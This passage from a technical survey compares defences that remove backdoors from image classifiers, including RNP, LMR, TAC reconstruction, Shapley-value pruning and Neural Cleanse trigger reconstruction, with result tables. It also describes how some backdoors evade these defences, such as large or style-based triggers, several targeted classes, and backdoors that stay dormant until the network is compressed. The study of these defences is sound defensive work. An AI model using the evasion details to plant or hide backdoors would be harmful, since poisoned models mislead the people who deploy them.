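These ASR figures include images that already belong to the target class, so a network without a backdoor would score about 10%. On the small VGG, AWM kept 12 points more accuracy than ANP, which is consistent with the argument. But I-BAU did about as well as AWM there, so weight masks had no clear advantage over fine-tuning with this much data. AWM's lead over I-BAU grew as the number of images fell, down to one per class.

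An ablation that replaced ANP's neuron masks with soft weight masks, while still perturbing parameters instead of images, supports the argument about small networks more directly. Against an attack with an invisible trigger, and with 100 clean images, the change raised the small VGG's ACC from 66.4% to 75.6%, while ResNet-18's fell from 81.8% to 80.5%. With 500 images, the VGG gained only 1.6 points. The comparison covers only this one attack on the VGG.

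AWM's success with so many masks also complicates Wu and Wang's view that ANP needs little data because it has few neurons to mask. AWM resembles fine-tuning in which weights can shrink but never grow or change sign, and this restriction may keep it from overfitting to a small clean set.

Another experiment masked one layer of the small VGG at a time. The text gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but the figures match the paper's test on traffic signs. Masking any one of the first three layers brought ASR below 10%, while masking only the sixth left it at 60%. This agrees with Wu and Wang's results on MNIST.

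### Making the network forget its clean task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, damage a network on purpose and use the repair to locate the backdoor. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) has three steps:

1. Train the network to misclassify the clean images by raising its loss on them. Every weight may change. Stop once accuracy has fallen to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.
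2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each neuron a mask that starts at 1. Adjust only the masks, between 0 and 1, to lower the loss on the same images.
3. Return to the original, undamaged network and prune the neurons whose masks ended below a threshold.

The clean images contain no trigger, so the first step mainly alters the weights that process ordinary features and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The damaged network then tends to assign every clean image to the target label, so the defender can also identify that label.

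In the second step the masks cannot exceed 1, so the repair can only turn neurons down. The neurons that push every image towards the target label are obvious candidates, and their masks fall. In Li and colleagues' slightly different explanation, the second step cannot restore the clean weights one by one, so it repurposes the backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features, which lowers those neurons' masks. Both explanations depend on the second step being coarser than the first. If the repair could change every weight, it could reverse the damage directly, and when Li and colleagues allowed this, the backdoor features barely changed.

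Both steps are necessary. On a BadNets network, learning the masks without first damaging the network left ASR at 100%. Wu and Wang's masks similarly failed without perturbation. Pruning after the damage, without the repair step, lowered ASR to 0% but also cut ACC to 40.5%.

In the main test, Li and colleagues used 12 attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images. RNP reduced the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. ANP left an average attack success rate of 14.3%, mostly because of one attack, which optimises poisoned images so that their internal features collide with those of clean ones. That attack's success rate was 74.8% after ANP and 1.8% after RNP. ANP did better against the input-aware attack, leaving a success rate of 9.2%, compared with 15.2% for RNP.

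RNP takes little compute. Damaging the network took 5 to 15 epochs and repairing it took 20. With 500 images in batches of 128, that is fewer than 150 updates, compared with ANP's 2,000 rounds. Damaging the network for too long lowers the final accuracy, so the defender has to stop when accuracy falls to chance level.

The threshold needs more care. On the BadNets network, Li and colleagues obtained these results:

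| Threshold | Neurons pruned | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.2% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.9% |

Between thresholds of 0.65 and 0.7, ASR drops from 81% to almost nothing while ACC changes by about half a point. A defender without the trigger would see only the change in ACC. Li and colleagues recommend pruning until ACC has fallen by about two points. That works here, but a defender who stopped pruning slightly earlier would have left most of the backdoor in place.

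This may help explain why later tests of RNP disagree. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) gave it 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, five times as much as Li and colleagues. Yang, Xu and colleagues gave it 1% clean data in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. All three groups used ResNet-18. The table shows the ASR after RNP. LIRA is an attack that learns a barely visible trigger for each image.

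| Attack | Li and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| Trojan | 2.2% | 99.9% | 3.0% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 11.0% | 87.8% | 0.6% |
| Input-aware | 15.2% | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| LIRA | 13.5% | 91.0% | 0.9% |

In the test by Iwahana and colleagues, RNP lowered ACC by less than 0.2 points on average, which suggests it pruned very little. A threshold just below the useful range would cause this, though differences in how the groups trained their networks could also contribute. Yang and colleagues found that RNP worked well against most attacks but failed completely against DFST, which uses a change of image style as its trigger. DFST's success rate after RNP was 99.9%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 4.6%.

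Li and colleagues also report two weaknesses of RNP. On EfficientNet-B0, a lightweight architecture, it removed a BadNets backdoor but cut ACC from 76.7% to 65.6%. When the attacker poisoned only 250 of the 50,000 training images, ACC fell to 56.3%. They suspect that a backdoor trained on so few images is located among the neurons used for clean images.

### Comparing stored statistics with clean data

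Batch-normalisation pruning, from *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng and colleagues, 2022), needs no optimisation. During training, each batch normalisation layer keeps running averages of every channel's mean and variance, which the network later uses to classify single images. Any triggers in the training data influence those averages. A defender can run clean images through the network, measure each channel's mean and variance, and prune the channels where these differ most from the stored averages.

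Suppose a backdoor channel's value before normalisation averages −1 on ordinary images and 9 on images with the trigger, with a variance of 1 within each group. If 5% of the training images carry the trigger, the stored mean is −0.5 and the stored variance is 5.75. On clean images the defender measures a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, so the difference in variance identifies the channel more clearly than the difference in mean.

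This takes one pass over the clean images, which don't need labels. But the signal depends on how many training images carried the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the stored variance in the example drops to about 1.5, which would be harder to tell from the ordinary variation in a small clean set. The method also relies on the attacker not changing the stored statistics. An attacker who controls training could run clean images through the finished network to update the averages before releasing it. Networks without batch normalisation have no stored statistics to check.

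### Trigger-activated change

A defender who had the trigger could measure each neuron's part in the backdoor directly. For a neuron with output *a*, the trigger-activated change (TAC) on an image *x* is

TAC(*x*) = *a*(*x* with the trigger) − *a*(*x*)

averaged over many images. A neuron that outputs 0.1 on clean images and 2.1 on the same images with the trigger has a TAC of 2. The measure comes from work on channel Lipschitz pruning, a method that needs no data, and researchers use it to check whether a defence has picked the right neurons.

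Iwahana and colleagues estimate TAC without the trigger, but only in the layer just before the final classifier, where the effects of earlier layers accumulate. For each class *k*, they look for the smallest shift *s* which, added to that layer's outputs, makes the classifier choose *k* for every clean image:

minimise ½‖*s*‖² subject to (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · (*h*ᵢ + *s*) ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other class *j*

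Here *h*ᵢ is the layer's output for image *i*, and *w*ₖ and *w*ⱼ are the classifier's weights for the two classes. A single shift has to work for all images, just as a single trigger does.

With 2,500 images and ten classes, this gives 22,500 conditions for each class. But only the image that is hardest to move matters for each competing class, so nine conditions remain. A standard solver then finds the exact answer without searching through the rest of the network.

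The reasoning is that a trigger is small but sufficient to produce the target label, so the smallest sufficient shift should resemble its effect. However, the trigger's effect may not be small, since a faint change to an image can cause a large change deep inside a network. Better evidence comes from Iwahana and colleagues, who plotted the shift for the target class against the true TAC for each neuron in a ResNet-18 and found a strong correlation.

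To find the target class, the method compares the lengths of the shifts across classes. A backdoor moves the boundary of the target class closer to the other images, so the target class should have an unusually short shift. The method expresses each length as a number of standard deviations from the average and, on CIFAR-10, flags any class below −2. Across six attacks, the target class scored between −2.92 and −2.35, and no other class scored below −0.55. In a network without a backdoor, the lowest score was −1.48.

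This test assumes a single target class. If two of ten classes had equally short shifts and the other eight had equally long ones, the two short shifts would each score exactly −2, and neither would fall below the threshold. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so none may stand out. Iwahana and colleagues leave networks with several target classes to future work.

They use the estimate to fine-tune the network for 50 epochs, training it to classify clean images correctly with and without the shift added to the last layer's outputs. They also tried pruning with the same estimate and found fine-tuning more effective. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 2,500 clean images, average ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.4% and ACC from 93.7% to 92.2%. In the same test, ANP left an average ASR of 49.3%.

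Estimating where the backdoor acts added little in that test, however. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that does not identify neurons, reached an ASR of 2.0% with slightly higher ACC. On ResNet-50, the estimate appeared to help, with an average ASR of 1.7% compared with 6.5% for FT-SAM.

### Retraining first and pruning what changed

Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, uses retraining to identify which features to prune. Much like RNP, it first makes a copy of the network forget the clean images, then takes the class the copy now favours as the target label. It then retrains the original network to keep clean images away from that class.

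A logit is the score a classifier gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities. For each clean image from outside the target class, LMR adds a penalty unless the highest other logit exceeds the target class's logit by at least 3. If the target class's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 5, the penalty is 4 − 5 + 3 = 2. A trigger then has to raise the target class's logit much further to change the prediction. Another penalty applies when the correct class's logit is not at least 0.5 above the next highest. The ordinary classification loss leaves out images of the target class, so the network gradually stops recognising that class. The stage ends when accuracy on the target class is close to chance or after a set number of steps.

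The defender must now restore the target class, and ordinary fine-tuning could bring the backdoor back with it. LMR prunes before this happens. For each input *j* of the final layer, it calculates

*s*ⱼ = |new weight from *j* to the target class − old weight from *j* to the target class|

It removes a fixed fraction of the inputs, starting with those with the largest changes, by setting their weights to every class to zero and freezing them. Light fine-tuning on all the clean data, including the target class, then restores accuracy but cannot reconnect the removed features.

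In a typical image classifier, each input to the final layer summarises one channel of the last convolutional layer, so LMR prunes in roughly the same place as fine-pruning, far from the early layers that gave the best results with AWM. LMR can prune this late because the retraining has already changed the whole network. A weakness of the score is that the first stage suppresses the target class as a whole, so a large change may mark a feature that genuine images of that class need.

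With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, LMR reduced average ASR over nine attacks from 96.8% to 0.5% and ACC from 95.6% to 95.0%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it reduced average ASR over seven attacks from 94.2% to 0.7%. It is unclear how much of this comes from pruning. The ablation in the main paper varies the penalties of the first stage. ASR stayed at 92.7% with ordinary retraining alone and fell to 0.7% with both penalties.

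Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the network. In one such attack, the ASR rose from 0.4% to 99.99% after the user pruned half of the network to save computation. When the defender applied LMR before this compression, the ASR afterwards was 1.5%, compared with 7.6% for RNP.

### The methods compared

The table includes ANP for reference. Amounts of data are those of the main tests on CIFAR-10.

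| Method | Signal that marks a component as suspect | Unit masked | Data required | Are weights retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Clean images go wrong when the neuron's parameters change | Neuron | 500 labelled clean images | No |
| AWM | The weight helps an added input pattern cause errors | Single weight, with a soft mask | 10 to 5,000 labelled clean images | No, but masks can shrink them |
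| RNP | The mask falls when a damaged network relearns clean images | Neuron | 500 labelled clean images | Only in a temporary copy |
| Batch-normalisation pruning | Stored mean and variance differ from those on clean images | Neuron | Clean images, labels not needed | No |
| TAC reconstruction | A small shift in the last layer's outputs produces the target label | None in the main version | 2,500 labelled clean images | Yes |
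| LMR | The weight to the target class changes most during retraining | Input of the final layer | 1% labelled clean data | Yes, before and after pruning |

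## Attributing attack success to neurons with Shapley values

A defender who had the trigger could test a neuron by removing it and measuring how far the attack success rate (ASR) falls. This test can miss every neuron in the backdoor, even though it seems the most direct one available.

A network might have three neurons, A, B and C, where either A or B is enough to sustain the backdoor and C has nothing to do with it. Removing any one neuron leaves ASR at 100%, so no neuron seems to matter when each is tested alone, even though removing A and B together would bring ASR to zero.

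Real networks have this kind of redundancy too. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), which introduced the detector of that name, Wang, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on images with a trigger than on clean images. The top 1% were enough to make the backdoor work with the rest of the layer switched off. But in a network that classifies German traffic signs, they had to prune about 30% of the layer before ASR fell to nearly zero. They attributed this to lower-ranked neurons that could also make the backdoor work.

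*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021; presented at CVPR 2022) introduced ShapPruning, a defence designed to account for such interactions. ShapPruning scores each neuron by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's reward among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part.

### Averaging over all orders

Suppose the defender removes all three neurons one after another and credits each with the drop in ASR at the moment it goes. The credit depends on the order, so the defender repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

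| Order of removal | Drop when A goes | Drop when B goes | Drop when C goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

These averages are the Shapley values. Unlike the one-at-a-time test, they separate A and B from C.

The general formula groups together orders that give the same result. Let *v*(*S*) be the ASR when the network keeps only the neurons in the set *S*. In a network of *n* neurons, the Shapley value of neuron *i* is

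φᵢ = (1/*n*) · Σ over *S* of [ *s*! (*n* − 1 − *s*)! / (*n* − 1)! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and *s* is the number of neurons in *S*. For neuron A there are four such sets: the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. Their weights are 1, ½, ½ and 1, and adding A raises ASR by 100, 0, 100 and 0 points. The weighted sum is 150, and a third of that is 50.

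Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, prefer this formula to other ways of sharing out credit because it is the only one with all of the following properties. A neuron that never changes the outcome gets zero, and two neurons that are interchangeable in every situation get the same value. If the outcome is a sum of several measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for each. The values of all neurons add up to the whole effect, which *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) writes as the outcome with every neuron present minus the outcome with none.

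ASR is an average over images, so a neuron's Shapley value for ASR is the average of its Shapley values for the individual images. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) interprets a neuron's Shapley value as the expected change from pruning it after a random set of other neurons has already been removed. This interpretation suits a defender better than the one based on players and rewards.

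The Shapley value does not determine how many neurons to prune, though. If the backdoor in the example instead needs both A and B, removing either one brings ASR to zero, and whichever is removed first gets all the credit. Over the six orders, A and B again average 50 each and C averages 0. The scores are the same as before, but one removal is enough, whereas the first network needed two. The defender therefore has to prune neurons in ranked order and measure ASR along the way.

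### Estimating the values by sampling

Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, and ten in 3,628,800. A network like ResNet-18 has thousands of neurons, so trying every order is impossible. The usual solution is Monte Carlo estimation, which draws some orders at random and averages each neuron's credit over them.

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the first example, neuron A's credit is 0 or 100 with equal probability, so the standard error is 50 points with one order and about 7 points with 50 orders. An error of 7 points is small enough to tell A from C but not to rank A against B.

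Each order also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to measure ASR again after every removal. With 4,810 neurons, 50 complete orders require about 240,000 measurements, each of which runs the triggered images through the network.

Ghorbani and Zou found that the defender can skip much of this work because few neurons matter. They scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, by their contribution to accuracy. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

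They used two shortcuts. Once the removals in an order have ruined the network's performance, their algorithm stops measuring and records a contribution of zero for every remaining neuron. It also keeps a confidence interval for each neuron's value and samples a neuron again only while its interval contains the *k*-th largest estimate, where *k* is the number of top neurons wanted. This second shortcut is a multi-armed bandit method, a way of deciding which uncertain options to try next. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the second shortcut to find important neurons. ShapPruning has its own version of both.

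### Reconstructing the trigger and choosing the target label

To measure ASR at all, the defender needs triggered images. Guan and colleagues make them with a reconstructed trigger, which they obtain much as Neural Cleanse does. For each class *c*, the defender searches for a pattern *t* and an opacity *p* between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and changes each clean image *x* to

*x*′ = (1 − *p*) ⊙ *x* + *p* ⊙ *t*

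A pixel with opacity 0 stays as it was, and a pixel with opacity 1 takes its colour from the pattern. The search looks for the *p* and *t* that minimise

*L*(*x*′, *c*) + λ · ‖*p*‖₁

where *L*(*x*′, *c*) is small when the network assigns the changed images to class *c*, and ‖*p*‖₁ is the sum of all the opacities, which measures the trigger's size. The number λ controls how strongly the search prefers small triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the result still sends more than 99% of the clean images to class *c*.

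Some pattern of this kind exists for every class, with or without a backdoor, because covering enough of an image will change its label. The pattern has to be large for an ordinary class but need not be larger than the attacker's own trigger for the target label, so the defender looks for a class whose pattern is abnormally small.

Neural Cleanse decides what counts as abnormal by calculating an anomaly index:

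|size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an unusually small trigger and an index above 2. In their tests, six backdoored networks each had an index above 3, and the matching networks without backdoors had indices below 2. The detector also flagged some classes that were not backdoor targets, including 23 of the 1,283 people in a face-recognition network.

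Guan and colleagues calculate the MAD from only the classes below the median, instead of from all of them, because the search sometimes fails to find a small trigger for an ordinary class and returns a very large one. They report that this caused false alarms. It could also hide a real backdoor. Suppose the ten trigger sizes are 20, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 200, 300, 400 and 500. The median is 105 and the MAD of all ten is 60, so the class with the smallest trigger has an index of only 0.96. Using only the classes below the median reduces the MAD to 25, which raises the index to 2.3 and flags the class.

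### Scoring and pruning the neurons

The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to the clean images, then removes neurons in random order and records how much each removal lowers ASR. ASR usually collapses after a small fraction of the neurons have been removed, so measuring the rest would waste time. ShapPruning therefore abandons each order once ASR falls below a threshold, for example 20%, and starts a new one.

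The neurons that remain at that point get no score from the abandoned order, whereas Ghorbani and Zou's shortcut gives them a zero. Guan and colleagues object that an important neuron can come late in an order by chance and get a zero only because other neurons had already disabled the backdoor. These zeros do no harm over thousands of orders, since the neuron's true contribution at that point is close to zero, but over a few dozen they add noise that can push an important neuron far down the ranking. Guan and colleagues found that estimates with zeros fluctuated and needed many more orders to converge.

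Leaving these scores out changes what the average measures. In the example where the backdoor needs both A and B, whichever neuron is removed first scores 100 and ends the order, so the other gets no score. Both neurons average 100 instead of 50, and the values no longer add up to the total ASR. ShapPruning therefore estimates how much a neuron contributes while the backdoor still works. Only the ranking matters for pruning, and it is unchanged in this example.

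Stopping early also leaves the defender with few measurements. If ASR typically collapsed after 10% of the neurons had gone, 50 random orders would measure each neuron only about five times. Guan and colleagues deal with this by moving the likeliest backdoor neurons towards the front, using a rule called ε-greedy:

1. Use random orders at first, and keep a running average score for each neuron.
2. Put the neurons with the highest averages in a top group.
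3. Build each new order one neuron at a time. With probability 1 − ε, draw the next neuron at random from the top group, and otherwise draw it from the rest.
4. Update the averages and the top group after each order.

With ε = 0.3, about seven of every ten early removals come from the top group. The other three give a neuron with unluckily low scores another chance. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget in ANP.)

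To check ShapPruning's accuracy, Guan and colleagues ran it with 50 orders on one network. The first 30 were random, the next 10 used ε = 0.5, and the last 10 used ε = 0.3. As a reference, they ran plain Monte Carlo estimation with 5,000 orders. Of the 50 neurons that ShapPruning ranked highest, 46 were among the reference's top 70. With the same number of orders, only 27 of the top 50 from Ghorbani and Zou's bandit method were. Guan and colleagues think the bandit method's confidence intervals are too conservative, so it samples unimportant neurons for too long.

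This supports ε-greedy sampling for a defender who is short of time, but the test is lenient, since a neuron ranked in the top 50 passes even if it is 70th in the reference ranking. The test also stops the bandit method long before it is designed to stop.

Finally, the defender prunes the neurons with the highest scores, about 1% of the network, and fine-tunes on whatever clean data they have. Measuring ASR with the reconstructed trigger as they go helps them decide when to stop, whereas a defender using ANP has only ACC to guide them.

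In ShapPruning, Guan and colleagues treat each neuron as a player and never score edges, but some later descriptions of the method get this wrong. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, a paper on removing connections from language models, write that ShapPruning estimates Shapley values "for every edge" and then ablates neurons. Scoring edges would take more computation. The second convolutional layer of the BadNets digit network, for example, has 32 neurons but 512 incoming edges, so the defender would have 16 times as many components to remove and measure in that layer.

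### Tests with one image per class

Guan and colleagues gave the defender one clean image per class, or ten images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 43 for the German traffic signs. They compared ShapPruning with fine-pruning and with two defences that also reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and GangSweep. Neural Cleanse repairs a network by training it to classify images correctly even when they carry the reconstructed trigger. GangSweep works similarly but uses a generative network to produce the triggers.

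The first table gives the ASR (%) after each defence. The first four rows are BadNets attacks triggered by a coloured square. The trigger in the glasses attack is an ordinary pair of glasses.

| Test (ASR) | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | GangSweep | ShapPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00 | 3.02 | 29.87 | 80.33 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.57 | 10.19 | 46.32 | 100.00 | 0.06 |
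| Traffic signs | 99.60 | 6.16 | 4.76 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Faces | 99.82 | 0.61 | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Input-aware, MNIST | 99.37 | 2.66 | 43.55 | 32.05 | 0.15 |
| Trojan, traffic signs | 92.06 | 2.56 | 2.01 | 10.91 | 0.98 |
| Glasses, faces | 100.00 | 0.05 | 64.34 | 54.21 | 0.60 |
| WaNet, traffic signs | 98.10 | 10.82 | 97.11 | 90.24 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 100.00 | 0.79 | 43.10 | 57.73 | 0.48 |
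| ResNet-34, faces | 99.98 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 6.55 | 0.07 |

The second table gives the ACC of the same networks, also in per cent.

| Test (ACC) | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | GangSweep | ShapPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.02 | 97.00 | 98.64 | 95.30 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.05 | 35.39 | 78.98 | 83.45 | 85.63 |
| Traffic signs | 97.03 | 96.26 | 96.69 | 96.63 | 96.94 |
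| Faces | 98.93 | 97.49 | 95.66 | 90.90 | 98.61 |
| Input-aware, MNIST | 99.41 | 98.12 | 99.32 | 88.85 | 99.29 |
| Trojan, traffic signs | 97.08 | 16.32 | 95.01 | 96.33 | 96.03 |
| Glasses, faces | 98.39 | 90.70 | 98.49 | 97.21 | 95.94 |
| WaNet, traffic signs | 98.21 | 37.90 | 97.92 | 96.28 | 97.54 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 95.17 | 17.03 | 90.44 | 89.46 | 92.25 |
| ResNet-34, faces | 98.37 | 97.93 | 98.65 | 56.84 | 98.49 |

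ShapPruning brought ASR below 1% in all ten tests. On CIFAR-10, with ten images, ASR fell from 99.57% to 0.06% while ACC fell by less than half a percentage point. In the first four tests, Neural Cleanse and GangSweep left a much higher ASR on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they had only ten images, than on the traffic signs and faces. Fine-pruning removed about a quarter of the neurons and, on CIFAR-10, had too little data to recover the lost accuracy. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the paper gives the same two figures for fine-pruning in a separate test on CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying error.

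For the face networks, one image per class is a much larger set. The version of the face dataset that Wang and colleagues used has 1,283 classes, so one image per class can be more clean data than the 500 images that Wu and Wang gave ANP.

ACC fell most on ResNet-18, by 2.92 points. An inaccurate trigger could cause such a loss by leading the defender to the wrong neurons, so Guan and colleagues repeated every experiment with the attacker's true trigger. On ResNet-18, ACC then ended at 92.71% instead of 92.25%, so most of the loss must come from the pruning and the light fine-tuning. In the glasses attack, the true trigger raised the final ACC from 95.94% to 97.26%, recovering more than half of the loss. In the other tests, ACC differed by about half a point or less between the two triggers. The differences in ASR were all below one point, too small to mean much.

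The repair takes longer than Neural Cleanse. On the traffic signs, Guan and colleagues spent 671 seconds reconstructing triggers and 586 seconds scoring neurons, a total of 1,257 seconds, compared with 705 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The reconstruction needs a separate search for every class. Wang and colleagues took 14.6 seconds per class on their face network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of others.

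ANP was not among the baselines, but the supplement to *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024), by Guan, Liang and He, tests both ANP and ShapPruning on CIFAR-10 networks with the same starting ACC and ASR. Each cell gives ACC and then ASR, in per cent. The low-frequency attack uses a smooth pattern as its trigger.

| Attack | No defence | ShapPruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
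| BadNets | 91.23 / 90.22 | 88.94 / 2.44 | 86.09 / 1.79 |
| Blend | 93.76 / 94.88 | 91.37 / 95.52 | 86.92 / 37.01 |
| SIG | 91.45 / 91.47 | 89.75 / 96.66 | 86.26 / 25.04 |
| Low-frequency | 93.76 / 86.74 | 91.12 / 89.36 | 84.76 / 17.78 |
| WaNet | 91.48 / 89.91 | 90.80 / 1.70 | 88.36 / 0.66 |

Averaged over the five attacks, ASR was 16.5% after ANP and 57.1% after ShapPruning, though ACC was about four points higher after ShapPruning. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ShapPruning, because ANP had 5% of the clean training data, or about 2,500 images, and Guan, Liang and He don't say how much ShapPruning had. They also ran ANP with the default settings of BackdoorBench, which may have used the true ASR to choose its threshold. But neither advantage could explain why ShapPruning had no effect on three of the attacks.

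### How good the reconstructed trigger has to be

Guan, Liang and He blame those three failures on inaccurate trigger reconstruction. That may not fully explain them, because ShapPruning often works with triggers that look quite different from the real ones. In the 2021 tests, the reconstructed BadNets triggers were in roughly the right place but had the wrong shape and colour, and they were smaller than the originals because the search penalises size.

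ShapPruning also reduced ASR to 0.15% on the input-aware attack and 0.93% on WaNet. These results are more surprising because neither attack has a fixed pattern to reconstruct, so whatever pattern the search found could not have been the attacker's trigger. Guan and colleagues conclude that even sample-specific triggers work through a small number of sensitive neurons. If so, a reconstructed trigger only has to activate the same neurons as the real one.

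This would also explain why Neural Cleanse left ASR at 97.11% on WaNet. Neural Cleanse trains the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger, and with so few images that training may not generalize to a real trigger that looks different. Removing the neurons that both triggers use disables the real one as well.

These two results provide less evidence about detection. The input-aware attack had already evaded Neural Cleanse in Nguyen and Tran's tests, and Guan and colleagues give no anomaly indices for either attack. A defender could still take the class with the smallest trigger as the target label, but would have less reason to believe the network had a backdoor.

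Sometimes the reconstructed and original triggers do not activate the same neurons to the same extent. Wang and colleagues found an example in a face-recognition network with a Trojan backdoor, whose original trigger was a square covering 7% of the image. The reconstructed trigger was less than a tenth of that size and appeared in a different place. The neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had an average output of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.1 with the original.

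They then pruned 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. ASR fell to 10.1% with the reconstructed trigger but was still 87.3% with the true one. A real defender would have seen only the lower figure and might have thought the repair nearly complete. Here Neural Cleanse's retraining did much better than pruning, lowering ASR with the true trigger to 3.7%, though it used a 10% sample of the training data.

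Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by their activity in one layer rather than by Shapley value, so their failure doesn't directly apply to ShapPruning. In the 2021 tests, ShapPruning removed a different Trojan backdoor almost completely. But any method that uses the reconstructed trigger both to select neurons and to check the result can fail in the same way.

Something similar probably happened with Blend, SIG and the low-frequency attack in 2024. In all three cases ASR was slightly higher after pruning, so ShapPruning must have removed neurons that the real triggers did not depend on. ACC fell by 1.7 to 2.6 points, too little to alert the defender.

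The reconstruction formula can represent Blend's trigger exactly, as a faint overlay with the same low opacity at every pixel, so the search could find it. But the search favors patterns with low total opacity. On a 32 × 32 image, an opacity of 0.1 everywhere adds up to about 102, roughly the same as a solid square of 10 × 10 pixels. If a smaller pattern can produce the target label through other neurons, the search will favor that pattern, and the defender will score those neurons instead. The search might also find a smaller trigger for another class, and the defender would then identify the wrong target label.

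This can't be the whole explanation, because WaNet also changes the entire image and ShapPruning removed it in both sets of tests. One possible reason is that Guan, Liang and He poisoned 10% of the training images for WaNet and only 1% for the other attacks, since WaNet did not work at 1%. A backdoor trained on more poisoned examples might respond to a wider range of patterns, but no experiment here tests this.

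An attacker can also interfere with how the defender identifies the target label. On 32 × 32 traffic-sign images, Wang and colleagues found that once the trigger was larger than about 14 × 14 pixels, the reconstructed trigger no longer stood out from those of the ordinary classes. The anomaly index also stopped working when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small triggers were no longer unusual. The search still found the correct trigger for every affected class, so a suspicious defender could inspect the triggers by eye or repair all the classes.

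A defense can miss some triggers when several target the same class. Wang and colleagues used nine white squares in different positions as triggers for one label, and a single run of Neural Cleanse found and repaired only one of them. Repeating the search and retraining three times brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. If the triggers depended on different neurons, a defender using ShapPruning would presumably also have to repeat the procedure, including the scoring.

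## Removing a backdoor with no clean data

Sometimes a defender has no clean data, for instance because the training images are private. This makes a repair harder to start, and the defender cannot measure ACC, so the method's settings have to work without tuning. Possible substitutes for clean data are artificial images recovered from the network, the network's weights, and the unlabelled inputs that arrive once the network is in use.

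### Recovering images from the network

ShapPruning needs clean images to carry the reconstructed trigger. Guan and colleagues also tested a version that makes its own. It adjusts the pixels of artificial images *x* until the network treats them like training images of a chosen class *y*, by minimising

α · *C*(*x*, *y*) + β · *B*(*x*) + γ · *P*(*x*)

*C* is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the network assigns the images to class *y*. Many meaningless patterns achieve that, so the other two terms push the search towards realistic pictures. *P* penalises large pixel values and abrupt variation between pixels. *B* compares the images with the statistics that batch normalisation stored during training:

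*B*(*x*) = Σ over layers *i* of div[ *N*(μᵢ(*x*), σᵢ(*x*)), *N*(μᵢ, σᵢ) ]

Here μᵢ(*x*) and σᵢ(*x*) are the mean and variance that the artificial images produce at layer *i*, while μᵢ and σᵢ are the stored values. The function div measures how far apart two normal distributions are.

The defender then reconstructs a trigger for each class and estimates each neuron's Shapley value for ASR, as with real images. Guan and colleagues found that pruning by these values alone reduced ACC more than it did with real images. They therefore also calculate each neuron's Shapley value for ACC, and prune only neurons that rank near the top for ASR and near the bottom for ACC. This spares neurons that contribute to both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

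They compared the result with fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, both run on the same recovered images, and with DeepInspect, an earlier defence that recovers images by its own method. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All figures are percentages.

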